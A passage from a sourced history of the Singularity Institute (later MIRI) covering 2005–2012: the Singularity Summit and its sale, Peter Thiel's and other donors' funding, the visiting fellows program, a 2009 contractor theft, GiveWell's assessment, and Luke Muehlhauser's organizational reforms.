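The Summit continued after its founder left. The institute held the next one in New York, eight months after Vassar announced that he was president, and Reinhart describes it as larger than the San Jose meeting. Labenz, then named Amy Willey, had started as an intern that September. She became executive producer in 2010 and held the role for the last three Summits while also serving as chief operating officer.

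An executive producer usually manages an event's budget, staff and schedule, but there is little detail about what Labenz did. In MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser thanked "dozens of staff members, contractors, and volunteers" for that year's Summit and said the event took a tremendous amount of work each year. One volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, transcribed the talks afterwards. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff profile *Amy Willey Labenz*, she later directed the charity's events, with a team of eleven.

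The Summit's first surplus came in her first year as producer. Reinhart called it a significant achievement because the Summit could now pay for itself and perhaps for other programs. He was writing before he had the 2010 tax return, so he probably learned of the surplus from the institute. The institute's staff also told GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", according to February 2011 interview notes held by Open Philanthropy, so the two statements may have the same origin.

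Whether the Summit made money also depends on what the institute counted as a cost. The staff listed Labenz's salary of about $50,000 a year separately from the Summit, but she must have spent part of her time on it. If the institute left her salary out, a slight surplus could easily have been a loss. MIRI has published the 2010 return, which may help clarify this, though the 2007 costs were scattered over several sections and Reinhart asked the institute to itemize its program spending in more detail.

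### What the institute got from it

The Summit's most visible benefit was attention. MIRI says the event regularly drew more than 800 people and that *TIME* magazine gave it a front-page article in 2010. In December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory expecting visitors from the institute, sent its staff a description that mentions about 1,000 attendees and coverage in *Forbes*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*.

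These figures do not show steady growth in attendance. Reinhart had heard that the 2010 Summit was the largest so far, but an audience of 1,000 would have been smaller than the 1,300 reported for the free Summit at Stanford in 2006, which may have been the best attended.

The Summit also gave the institute a reason to contact people who might have ignored a request for help with Friendly AI. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The 2012 program included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Judging by their titles, few of the 2012 talks were about making AI safe. GiveWell had also pointed out in 2011 that being invited to speak didn't commit anyone to the institute's views.

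It is much harder to say how many donors the Summit brought in. Donations rose from 2006, the year it began, and Reinhart attributed the increase to new large donors. Thiel was the most important of them, but he had agreed to match gifts by December 2005, five months before the first Summit, and his money helped pay for the conference. Other donors may well have learned of the institute there, but no published figures connect when each of them first attended with when they first gave.

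Reinhart still thought the Summit a success. He reasoned that its main benefits would come later, as attendees got to know one another and as unfamiliar ideas became respectable enough for experts to work on. This is plausible, but he had no measure of either effect. His argument that the benefits were "effectively free" is weaker, because even a conference that covers its expenses takes people's time away from other work, which mattered in an institute this small. In a later review, Open Philanthropy named co-hosting the Summit as one of the institute's main ways of spreading its ideas before 2013.

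### The sale

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. Despite the similar name, it was separate from the Singularity Institute. It was based at a NASA research park in California and taught executives and students about new technology. It also bought the institute's brand and the address singularity.org, so the institute had to find a new name. The institute was to remain a co-producer of the conference in some later years. MIRI's page lists no talks after 2012.

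Muehlhauser sold the Summit as part of a shift from building a movement to doing research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not support daily operations. If he kept to that plan, most of the money from selling a conference that Emerson had created to widen public discussion went to technical work.

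Neither side announced a price, and neither announcement explains how the two organizations settled the terms. The institute's tax return for the year of the payment, or the accountant's review for 2012, may give the price. The terms are of some interest because Kurzweil was a co-founder and the chancellor of Singularity University, and *Singularity Institute* lists him as a director of the institute in April 2011. If he was still on its board in December 2012, he would ordinarily have left the decision to the other directors.

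In its press release about the sale, Singularity University first said that the institute had founded the Summit, and further down that Kurzweil and Thiel had. In the newsletter, the institute thanked everyone who had made the Summit a success, "especially" Vassar and "Summit organizer Amy Willey", but did not mention Emerson. Anissimov, whose appointment Emerson had announced in his first bulletin, left the staff the following month.

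## Peter Thiel and the other large donors, 2005–2012

On 20 December 2005 Peter Thiel began matching other people's gifts to the institute, up to a total of $100,000. He had co-founded the online payment company PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. He offered ten times the matching money Emerson had sought from several donors in 2004. According to Timelines, the drive ended successfully on 19 February 2006. If other donors gave the full $100,000, the institute raised $200,000 in two months, about six times what it had held at the end of 2004.

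Thiel joined the board of advisors on 13 February, six days before the drive closed. Neither the gift nor the seat gave him formal control over the institute's spending.

It is unclear who brought Thiel to the institute. The best evidence is a comment Emerson left on the Fight Aging! blog in 2006. He declined sole credit for Thiel's support, which implies that he played some part, and said that Yudkowsky's work had especially impressed Thiel. That explains why Thiel gave, but not how he and the institute met.

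Thiel's own recollections don't settle the matter. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology, reported that he told a panel at the 2009 Summit he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". In a later speech to the Oxford Union, a debating society, he spoke of getting involved "twenty years ago", around 2003. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, transcribes the passage. If Thiel meant the institute, he knew of it before Emerson arrived in March 2004. But he was talking about several interests, and his earliest recorded support is the challenge of December 2005. Most likely Yudkowsky's writing won him over and Emerson arranged the gift, though somebody else may have introduced them.

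### Three donors in 2007

The next challenge, in May 2007, was apparently larger. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a life-extension website, puts the matching money at $400,000 and Thiel's share at half of that, or $200,000. But in *SIAI*, Reinhart used the tax returns and found that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007.

The two figures may both be right. The drive may have fallen short, or Thiel may have paid part of his share in 2008. The $400,000 may also have been the target for the whole drive, including the gifts to be matched. Thiel's half of the matching money would then have been $100,000, and he could have given another $25,000 separately. The figure from the returns is the better evidence of what he paid that year.

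Reinhart names two other large donors for 2007, Robert F. Zahra Jr., who gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, who gave $75,000. Thiel, by far the most famous of the three, gave $125,000, only $2,000 more than Zahra. Together the three gave $323,000.

Reinhart describes the institute's 2007 donations as "largely composed" of these gifts. If that means more than half, total donations were less than $646,000. The institute's 2007 return should contain the exact total.

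The institute had never had this much money. It probably took in less than $100,000 from all sources in 2004, and three people gave more than three times that in 2007. Even Cartmell gave over ten times as much as Edwin Evans, the largest donor in the spring of 2004.

The institute still depended on very few people and had grown mainly by finding richer donors. Reinhart had expected to find many small gifts from enthusiasts for future technology, and admitted that he "must have been out to lunch" when he predicted this.

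Some of the new money went into salaries. Reinhart found that officers' pay rose sharply in 2006, along with donations, then fell over the next few years even though donations kept growing. He took this as a sign that the institute was putting more of its money into programs. The institute ran a surplus every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it seems to have spent some of the money left over from 2007. Even so, he calculated that its reserves would not cover a full year of spending, so losing much of its donors' support would have forced it to cut its work.

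### The $1.6 million

Live Forever Club also says that Thiel's foundation has given the institute more than $1,627,000, but the April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation at exactly that amount.

An earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, from November 2021, gave the same total and listed the foundation as a past supporter, meaning it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Thiel's support had therefore effectively ended by the end of 2014.

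MIRI does not list Thiel separately from his foundation, so the total probably includes his personal gifts. In that case, the $100,000 from the first challenge and the $125,000 from 2007 make up 14% of the total. The remaining $1.4 million would average about $200,000 a year if he gave it between 2008 and 2014. If MIRI left out his personal gifts, he gave about $1.85 million altogether. Private foundations have to list their grants in their tax returns, so the Thiel Foundation's returns should show how much it gave and when.

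Thiel also used matching gifts to interest other rich people in the institute. At an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", his foundation offered to match whatever guests gave before New Year's Day to eight unusual charities, including the Singularity Institute, up to $1,000 per guest for each charity. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* gives a rough estimate of 200 guests. At that attendance, the match could have cost Thiel up to $1.6 million across the eight charities, including at most $200,000 for the institute. That total is separate from the $1.6 million he gave the institute over the years.

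### Tallinn, Evans and the donors who stayed

Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, rather than Thiel, backed the next large challenge, matching gifts dollar for dollar up to $125,000 from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Tallinn had helped develop Skype, and MIRI identifies Evans as a co-founder of the company Linc Global.

| Matching drive | Who put up the matching money | Matching money |
|---|---|---|
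| July–October 2004 | Jason Joachim and other donors | $10,000 planned |
| December 2005–February 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 |
| May 2007 | Thiel and at least one other donor | $400,000, according to Live Forever Club |
| December 2010–January 2011 | Tallinn and Evans | $125,000 |

The Tallinn–Evans challenge shows that the institute could now find matching money without Thiel, but all of it still came from two people. Small donors mattered more in these drives than their share of the money suggests, because a matching donor pays only if others do. A successful drive also showed the large donors that other people supported the institute. It is harder to know how much extra money the matching raised. If Tallinn and Evans would have given $125,000 anyway, the challenge may have changed little except the timing of other people's donations.

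Reinhart thought the institute was becoming less dependent on its largest donors. Its members told him that 2010 had been its best year for both the amount given and the number of donors, but he did not yet have that year's return. He still expected the return to show that the institute needed its large donors, and he recommended a broader base of support.

Some donors who gave small sums in 2004 later gave much more. By April 2026, MIRI credited Evans with $639,196 and Mikko Rauhala with $67,851. Jason Joachim's total reached $44,100, nearly all of it given before 2015. The totals for Evans and Rauhala include matching money that their gifts brought in, so they may have given less than MIRI lists. The institute evidently kept some early donors through several changes of leadership.

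Reinhart had never given to the institute when he began studying its returns, but by the end he had decided he should. MIRI lists his donations at $50,050. His case suggests that publishing accounts could raise money as well as satisfy the law, though before writing his review he had already pledged to pay for someone's place at one of the institute's training camps.

The contributor lists include only donors who gave $5,000 or more and want public recognition, and they leave out some important people. Zahra and the Atkinses are missing, although Zahra's gift in 2007 alone was 25 times the minimum. Cartmell is listed at $146,700, about half of it from 2007, so a ranking of early donors based on these lists would put him well above Zahra.

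### What Thiel thought he was funding

Ronald Bailey interviewed Thiel between sessions of the September 2007 Singularity Summit for "Technology Is at the Center" in *Reason*. When Bailey asked why he supported the institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He considered it a great example of the kind of cause he gave to, one that could benefit everyone but that no market would pay for. He said companies would not wait 20, 30 or 40 years for a result, and governments and universities avoided ideas that were too unconventional.

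Thiel said the singularity might come through computers, biotechnology, nanotechnology or the improvement of human intelligence, but that nobody could give it a probability. He thought the AI people hoped for might take centuries if computer chips stopped improving at their usual pace. He compared the singularity to the prospect of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century, which people would have been wise to worry about even though no one could have said how likely it was.

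Bailey asked Thiel about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up research on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because he thought it was too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, evil people would develop them, and that stopping everyone would take a totalitarian world government. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard" because he thought they would develop the technologies in a more benign way.

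This is close to the argument Brian Atkins made to the Extropians list in 2000. It is a reason to want careful people involved in the research, but a weaker reason for speed, since a careful group that hurries may have to be less careful. Thiel said he wanted "the technology arc" to be positive rather than negative, but he did not explain how going faster would leave enough time for that.

So Thiel wanted faster progress and seems to have regarded the institute's concern with safety as part of that progress. In May 2007, four months before the interview, the institute had changed its stated purpose to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. The institute then planned both to build AI and to make it safe, and a donor could read the statement as describing either aim.

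Two short biographies of Thiel mention the institute's work on developing AI but not any danger from it. His contributor's note at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, describes the institute as promoting "the development of artificial intelligence". A speaker's biography from 2012 or later at SMU, a university in Texas, mentions his funding of its AI research. Such notes are short and often written by assistants, so they are weak evidence of what Thiel believed, but they show how the institute was presented to his audiences.

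Thiel's offer of $100,000 in December 2005 transformed the institute's finances, but it was a modest experiment for him. In 2006 he pledged 35 times as much, $3.5 million in matching money, to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-aging research.

### Contacts, publicity and DeepMind

Thiel's support also gave the institute a well-known name and a place to meet people. He opened the 2007 Summit with a party at his San Francisco house, and Bailey guessed that about 100 people from the technology world came. Bailey met Thiel there for the first time and later published both the interview and a report on the conference, publicity the institute could hardly have afforded on its 2004 budget.

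There is no evidence that Thiel recruited Zahra or Cartmell, though his involvement may have reassured them. Both were giving large sums by the year after he joined the board of advisors. Evans, another large donor, had been giving since before Thiel's first challenge.

The most important contact was probably with DeepMind, the AI company of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel. Hagey says that Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman, and that these conversations contributed to the idea of OpenAI, which Altman went on to lead.

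Other evidence supports parts of this story. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, so the institute had brought them into the circle around Thiel in the year they started DeepMind. *Thiel on AI and racing with China*, an August 2024 LessWrong post, describes Thiel as a major investor in DeepMind and a founding investor in OpenAI. An introduction through the institute is therefore quite believable, but this evidence does not show that Yudkowsky made it. Vassar, who was the institute's president in 2010, or Labenz, who produced that year's Summit, could also have put the founders in touch with Thiel.

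Even if Yudkowsky made the introduction, the people who started and ran the conference deserve some credit for it, and Thiel himself chose to invest. The title of Hagey's article is also overstated. An early investor can matter a great deal to a new company, but DeepMind's founders might have found another, and the company's results came from its own researchers.

Hagey's book about Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), has a shorter account of the beginning, which Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes. She writes that Thiel started funding "Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute" in 2005, and that he and Yudkowsky created the Summit with Ray Kurzweil the next year. The 2005 date fits the December challenge. Her account of the Summit's creation leaves out Emerson and the Stanford program that hosted the first Summit.

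Thiel also backed people from the institute in other work. When Vassar left to start MetaMed in 2012, with Tallinn as a co-founder, Thiel invested $500,000, four times what he had given the institute in 2007. This may have been an ordinary investment, but Vassar had got to know a willing investor through a charity that could never have paid him much.

### Thiel turns against the institute

Thiel later came to think the institute had reversed its view of technology. In his Oxford Union speech, he recalled it pushing an "accelerationist utopian" view, which held that technology had to progress faster, with a little care. When he got back in touch with people there around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He compared them to an "escapist Burning Man camp" and said the institute had gone from transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology, to something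 "Luddite". He thought Yudkowsky's April 2022 post despairing of human survival confirmed his suspicion.

Thiel's memory of the early institute is partly right, but the institute became more cautious while he was supporting it. In 2000 its founders wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as they could, and when Thiel began to give, its website still described its mission as accelerating the singularity. In 2006, when Thiel was already an advisor, Emerson was taking a more cautious line. By 2010 the statement of purpose included improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

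Thiel's date for the change is more doubtful. In 2015 MIRI was working on the mathematics of safe AI, and its latest statement of purpose still allowed for building a superhuman AI if necessary. Yudkowsky's public campaign to halt advanced AI did not draw wide attention until 2023, according to Timelines. Thiel may have been describing the mood of the people he met, which a statement of purpose would not show. He may also have been projecting the despair of 2022 onto his conversations in 2015.

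Thiel did not say in that part of the speech that he stopped giving because of this disappointment, though the dates would fit, since his support had ended by 2015. He may have thought that the institute no longer needed his money once Tallinn and others were giving large sums.

Thiel had not always dismissed the danger of AI, either. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, an undated discussion on LessWrong, quotes his view that AI was worrying because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly. That was the problem the institute had set out to solve. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024, Thiel said the frightening story about AI was much more compelling than the hopeful one. He thought the Effective Altruists, a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI, were "winning the arguments". He did not treat their fears as silly, though he did not want them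 to win a ban on progress.

By September 2025 Thiel was much harsher. In a lecture on the Antichrist, he said that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Gizmodo, which took the remark from recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, wrote that Thiel was partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career and had helped him get his start. It is fair to call Thiel partly responsible, but not to credit him with the start, which the Atkinses paid for. Yudkowsky had been a research fellow for more than five years before Thiel's first recorded gift.

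## Research staff, visiting fellows and a theft under Michael Vassar, 2007–2012

By the summer of 2007 the institute could afford to support research by people other than Yudkowsky. That September it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Dr. Ben Goertzel* credits him with more than 70 publications and with founding Webmind, an AI company that had employed over 120 people. He was also acting chief executive of Novamente, a software company, and oversaw another, so he can only have worked for the institute part-time. Someone writing for the institute later said that it had never paid him a salary, and that funding one of his projects had been Emerson's idea.

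The project was presumably OpenCog, which the institute and Novamente launched in July 2008. OpenCog is open-source software meant to give researchers a shared platform for building artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, helped fund eleven interns that summer.

Google supported OpenCog again in 2009. Google's *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* lists eight student projects. One student planned to make virtual dogs and humanoids understand simple language, and another planned to extend a geneticists' tool so it could analyze brain data. The page describes OpenCog as the umbrella for the institute's applied research and includes a promise of "safe and beneficial" AI, but none of the eight project summaries mentions safety.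 OpenCog was more like Yudkowsky's open project of January 2000 than like the private team the founders chose later that year.

It is unclear exactly when Goertzel stopped being director. LessWrong's *Ben Goertzel* gives him the title in 2008. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Ben Goertzel*, a speaker's page for a 2009 conference, still uses it, and he spoke as director at the Summit that October. According to Timelines, OpenCog remained central to his work at the institute until 2010.

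None of these sources explains why the arrangement ended, but the most likely reason is disagreement over safety. Goertzel rejected the institute's case for Friendly AI and wrote an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. By February 2011 the institute's staff thought that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could work against their mission, and an open-source AI project publishes such knowledge by design. Goertzel had told the founders in 2000 that he worried more about evil people using an AI than about the AI itself, so the disagreement can't have been a complete surprise. OpenCog may also have lost its main supporter inside the institute when Emerson left. Goertzel stayed on as an advisor.

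### Vassar takes over

Michael Vassar was raising money for the institute before he ran it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* says that he raised a $200,000 challenge grant in the summer of 2007, while working for a music-licensing company. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), which announced him as president, he claimed "a major role in arranging matching funds" for the 2007 challenge. The size of the grant suggests that the $400,000 reported for the 2007 drive included both the grant and the donations it was meant to match. Both statements about his role probably come from Vassar himself, and neither names the donors he approached. If he is right, he deserves some of the credit for the institute's sudden wealth that year.

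Vassar had degrees in biochemistry and business, and had co-written an analysis of the dangers of molecular manufacturing. In his announcement, he asked donors, volunteers and would-be researchers to contact him rather than Emerson. He promised to continue the Summit, recruit research fellows, publish more, and give grants to outside scholars such as Shane Legg, who had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch.

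Some of the work Vassar announced had begun under Emerson. Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Tom McCabe and Rolf Nelson had already completed the content and algorithms of a forecasting tool, The Uncertain Future. Users would enter their estimates about future technology, and the program would show where those estimates contradicted one another. Development had started in 2008, and the institute put the tool online in October 2009, eight months into Vassar's presidency. The institute had also started a summer intern program in June 2008, a year before it invited its first visiting fellows.

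The institute still looked quiet to outsiders. One would-be volunteer, commenting on *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, could think of only three things there with any kind of schedule: "Vassar's ascension", the Google student projects and LessWrong.

### The visiting fellows

The Visiting Fellows Program began in the summer of 2009, when the institute brought 15 LessWrong readers to a large house in Santa Clara to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. That December, Salamon (2009) invited more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The institute offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other stipend. The fellows could write academic papers, work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), publicize The Uncertain Future or improve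 LessWrong's wiki.

Salamon did much of the recruiting herself. She urged people to write even if they doubted they were good enough, answered questions publicly, and advised a recent high-school dropout on what to learn. Nineteen people had emailed her by the time she wrote one of her replies. Her list of useful traits included mathematical brilliance as well as legal training, management experience and the ability to "get mundane stuff done in a reliable manner". Jasen Murray took the first inquiries and was running the program by early 2011.

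An old page on the institute's website described the sort of programmer who could help build a Friendly AI, and it set the standard so high that several readers had concluded they could help only by donating. One of them applied to the program that day. In the same discussion, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky conceded that the page needed updating. He added that Salamon, "and in general the Vassarian lineage", were "more effective cooperators than I am", and that he could work with only a much smaller set of people. This is some of the best evidence for what Vassar contributed, because Yudkowsky had no reason to exaggerate it. The word "lineage" suggests that Vassar had brought in Salamon and others, though she was working on The Uncertain Future before he became president.

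By May 2010 fellows were staying from a week to three months, according to Salamon's *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). One of the first group, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of vacation there working on the Summit's website, on The Uncertain Future and on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. He then came back to find a job nearby, planning to donate part of his pay.

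Another fellow, Kaj Sotala, helped Yudkowsky write. Yudkowsky was making slow progress on his rationality book without the constant feedback he had got from blogging, so he came to the house to see whether having people watch him work would help. With Sotala beside him, he beat his previous record for words written in a day.

### What they wrote in 2009

Reinhart's *SIAI* reproduces the institute's own list of papers and talks for 2009. It contains five papers, none of them by Yudkowsky.

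| Paper | Written by | Presented at |
|---|---|---|
| *Changing the frame of AI futurism* | Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Tom McCabe, Rolf Nelson and Michael Anissimov | European conference on computing and philosophy, July |
| *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* | Carl Shulman | The same conference |
| *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* | Carl Shulman and Henrik Jonsson | Asia-Pacific conference on computing and philosophy, October |
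| *Which Consequentialism?* | Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton | The same conference |
| *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* | Peter de Blanc | None listed |

The list also has five talks. Salamon gave three, one at the Santa Fe Institute and two at the Summit. Goertzel and Yudkowsky each gave one at the Summit, and Yudkowsky's talk is his only item among the ten on the list.

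A tenth understates Yudkowsky's share of the institute's intellectual work. He finished the Sequences that April, and many of the fellows had found the institute through LessWrong. But the list shows that, nine years after its founding, the institute could produce research he had not written. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers, more than anyone else.

It is harder to say how much of this the Visiting Fellows Program produced. Reinhart's list identifies de Blanc as a visiting fellow, but most of the writing for the two July conference papers was probably done before the program began in June. In 2010 the institute published a list of further papers it wanted to produce. One of the people involved later admitted that they had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to write them, through the program or otherwise. Many of the papers appeared after long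 delays.

### The theft

Amy Willey Labenz began an administrative internship at the institute in September 2009. She had a law degree from New York University, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November she noticed discrepancies in the accounts that turned out to result from a theft by a former contractor. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return.

The contractor had taken the equivalent of nearly a fifth of the institute's gross receipts for 2009, which were $631,794. The job required access to the institute's money, and nobody was watching that access closely enough. The theft was discovered in Vassar's first year as president and the loss appears on that year's return, but without the dates of the withdrawals it is impossible to divide the blame between Emerson's management and Vassar's.

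Vassar told supporters about the theft in an email that December. He wrote that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, that he had to limit what he said while legal action was pending, and that they could send him further questions. The board had discussed whether to disclose the theft, knowing that donors might punish the institute. According to someone who took part in the decision, the directors chose to report it because they owed donors honesty and because such thieves often move from one charity to the next when nobody prosecutes.

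The institute pressed criminal charges rather than filing a civil suit, hoping to deter others from stealing. In the spring of 2011 it had still not recovered most of the money. A year later it had won judgments for much of it, though it had not necessarily collected the money, and was going back to court for the rest.

After the theft, according to comments under *SIAI*, board members could check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. The board's membership had also changed a good deal, and by 2011 it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. The donors' majority allowed them to dismiss the president or overrule the institute's best-known founder, a power Thiel had never had as an advisor. It is unclear whether the theft caused the change in the board, though people who had given large sums had an obvious reason to want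 closer supervision.

Some LessWrong readers thought the damage went beyond the money. One found it embarrassing that an organization devoted to saving humanity had failed to protect itself against such an ordinary risk. Another asked how the institute would keep dangerous AI code safe if it could not protect a bank account. A third replied that Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff kept their AI work separate from everything else, and that people usually accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive. This answers the question about code, but the first complaint was fair, since supporters gave the institute money because they trusted its judgment about risk.

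Labenz became chief compliance officer in December 2009 and chief operating officer the following April, seven months after arriving as an intern. By 2011 only she and Vassar had full access to the accounts.

### GiveWell looks at the institute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave his first impressions of the institute in *Singularity Summit*, a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog. He wrote that he knew the institute only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar. He liked what he had seen of Vassar and counted him among people who thought "critically and analytically" about how to do as much good as possible. He also thought AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate.

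One reader, Paul Crowley, suggested that a charity that reduced existential risk even slightly would do far more good than the most efficient charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with this as stated, but he was not convinced that any project he had heard of would do this. He did not want to fall for "Pascal's Mugging", which means being talked into a bad bet because the promised payoff is huge and nobody can say exactly how improbable it is.

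Another reader, Nick Beckstead, pointed out that voting in a swing state is not foolish, even though a voter there may have only about a one in ten million chance of deciding a US presidential election. He added that people can be confident a probability is above some low threshold even when they can't give an exact figure. Karnofsky accepted that small probabilities could matter, and he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. But he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. Beckstead's argument requires some reason to think this particular group could help, and Karnofsky had not found one.

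Karnofsky looked further in February 2011, when he interviewed Murray and others about who was doing what and what it cost. The table lists the work and pay he noted.

| Person | Work in early 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Turning the Sequences into two books | About $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar | President; planning a "Persistent Problems Group" | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey Labenz | Chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
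| Anna Salamon | With Shulman, getting the institute's ideas into academic publications | $36,000 a year |
| Jasen Murray | Running the fellows program | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk | Preparing work for a conference on general AI | $1,500 a month each, with room and board |

These figures are rough. Someone close to the institute later complained that Murray was the wrong person to ask, but Labenz read Karnofsky's notes and sent corrections. The figure for Yudkowsky is a little low. The tax return lists his 2009 salary as about $95,000 because the payroll company paid him for a thirteenth month. That implies about $88,000 a year, and he said his pay hardly changed between 2008 and 2010. By either figure, Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, earned considerably more than its president.

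The fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The program and the four salaries together cost $406,000, out of a total budget of around $500,000. Much of that went to research and writing, and much also went to housing and feeding young people who might not become researchers. Murray said that the program had almost paid for itself in donations, though he had an interest in its success. The program was due to end in March 2011, and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it.

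The institute had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Karnofsky's hosts told him they had no immediate plans for more money. If they ever had the right team and theory for building a Friendly AI, the project could cost several million dollars a year.

Karnofsky's main doubt was about the team. If its members had rare insight, he argued, they should be able to use it to produce something that others had tried and failed to produce, such as a patent, a commercial product or a notable publication. The staff answered that the institute had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky had dropped the Flare programming language because he decided it was the wrong problem. This explains its cancellation more directly than the loss of the Atkinses' money does.

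They also worried that a commercial success in AI could help others build dangerous AI. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff disagreed but said they might change their minds. His test was reasonable for a donor with no way to judge the theory, although a group with real insights that were too dangerous to publish would also have failed it.

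Vassar's Persistent Problems Group was partly an attempt to pass this kind of test. He wanted to assemble recognized experts to make sense of confusing research on practical subjects such as diet. The group would be useful in itself and would show that the institute's people were good at reasoning. Murray understood that it would also do experiments, employing young scientists full-time so that they wouldn't have to teach or apply for grants. It needed funding, and Vassar had not decided whether it would belong to the institute.

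Timelines says that Karnofsky questioned the group's relevance to AI risk, but that criticism came from LessWrong readers and does not appear in his notes. One reader was surprised that the institute was considering the idea. Another asked why the group would do better than scientists who already write surveys of their own fields. Both doubts were reasonable, since a small organization with a list of unwritten papers on AI had little attention to spare for nutrition.

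Vassar gave up the presidency in 2012 for MetaMed, a company that sold wealthy clients personal reviews of the medical research on their conditions. The idea was similar to that of the Persistent Problems Group, which would have reviewed research on diet for the public. According to the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter, Vassar was at "Panacea Research", which may have been another name for MetaMed.

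## Luke Muehlhauser and the conversion into a research institute, 2011–2015

In early 2011 Luke Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles and did not think he was special enough to apply to the institute, even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, a volunteer there, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. Muehlhauser began as an intern that April, joined the staff as a researcher in September and became executive director in November, within nine months of first getting in touch. He told the story in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2011), recorded soon after his appointment.

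Muehlhauser had started as a critic of the institute, and its lack of academic papers was his largest concern. In March 2011 he posted advice on LessWrong about how it could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. After he arrived he changed his mind about journals, which could delay a paper by four months to two years and required many hours of polishing after the important ideas were on paper. He still wanted the institute to write more, and he estimated that it had ideas for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had written up.

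As an intern, Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours working with other staff on the institute's first strategic plan, which the board ratified. That summer the institute asked donors to fund a full-time job for him. They could earmark gifts for his salary, and a matching drive worth up to $125,000 doubled what they gave. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the drive. If he was right, the story's readers probably helped pay his salary.

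Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, resigned at the end of the summer for a business opportunity. At about the same time, the institute hired Carl Shulman as a researcher and made Helm director of development, in charge of fundraising. Vassar was starting his medical company and had offered to give up his salary while keeping the title of president. That left the institute with no one to run it day to day, and Muehlhauser said he was "the favorite choice for the job". He admitted that the institute had also lost a researcher by promoting him.

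### What Muehlhauser found and what he changed

In May 2012 Muehlhauser posted a long comparison of the institute before and after September 2011, when it hired him and Helm. The table lists the main items.

| | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor records | No database, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Strategy | No plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Reports to supporters | Very few | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |
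| Management | Little supervision and no work logs | Regular meetings with each employee, and work logs from everyone |
| Project costs | Almost no tracking, except by Labenz for the 2011 Summit | Tracking of major projects where possible |
| Bookkeeping | Accountant's advice ignored | Work under way with the accountant to follow it |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Very few | More expected in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

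Muehlhauser thought the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function" and did not claim that this made it look good. The last row was a forecast, and some of the other changes were still in progress.

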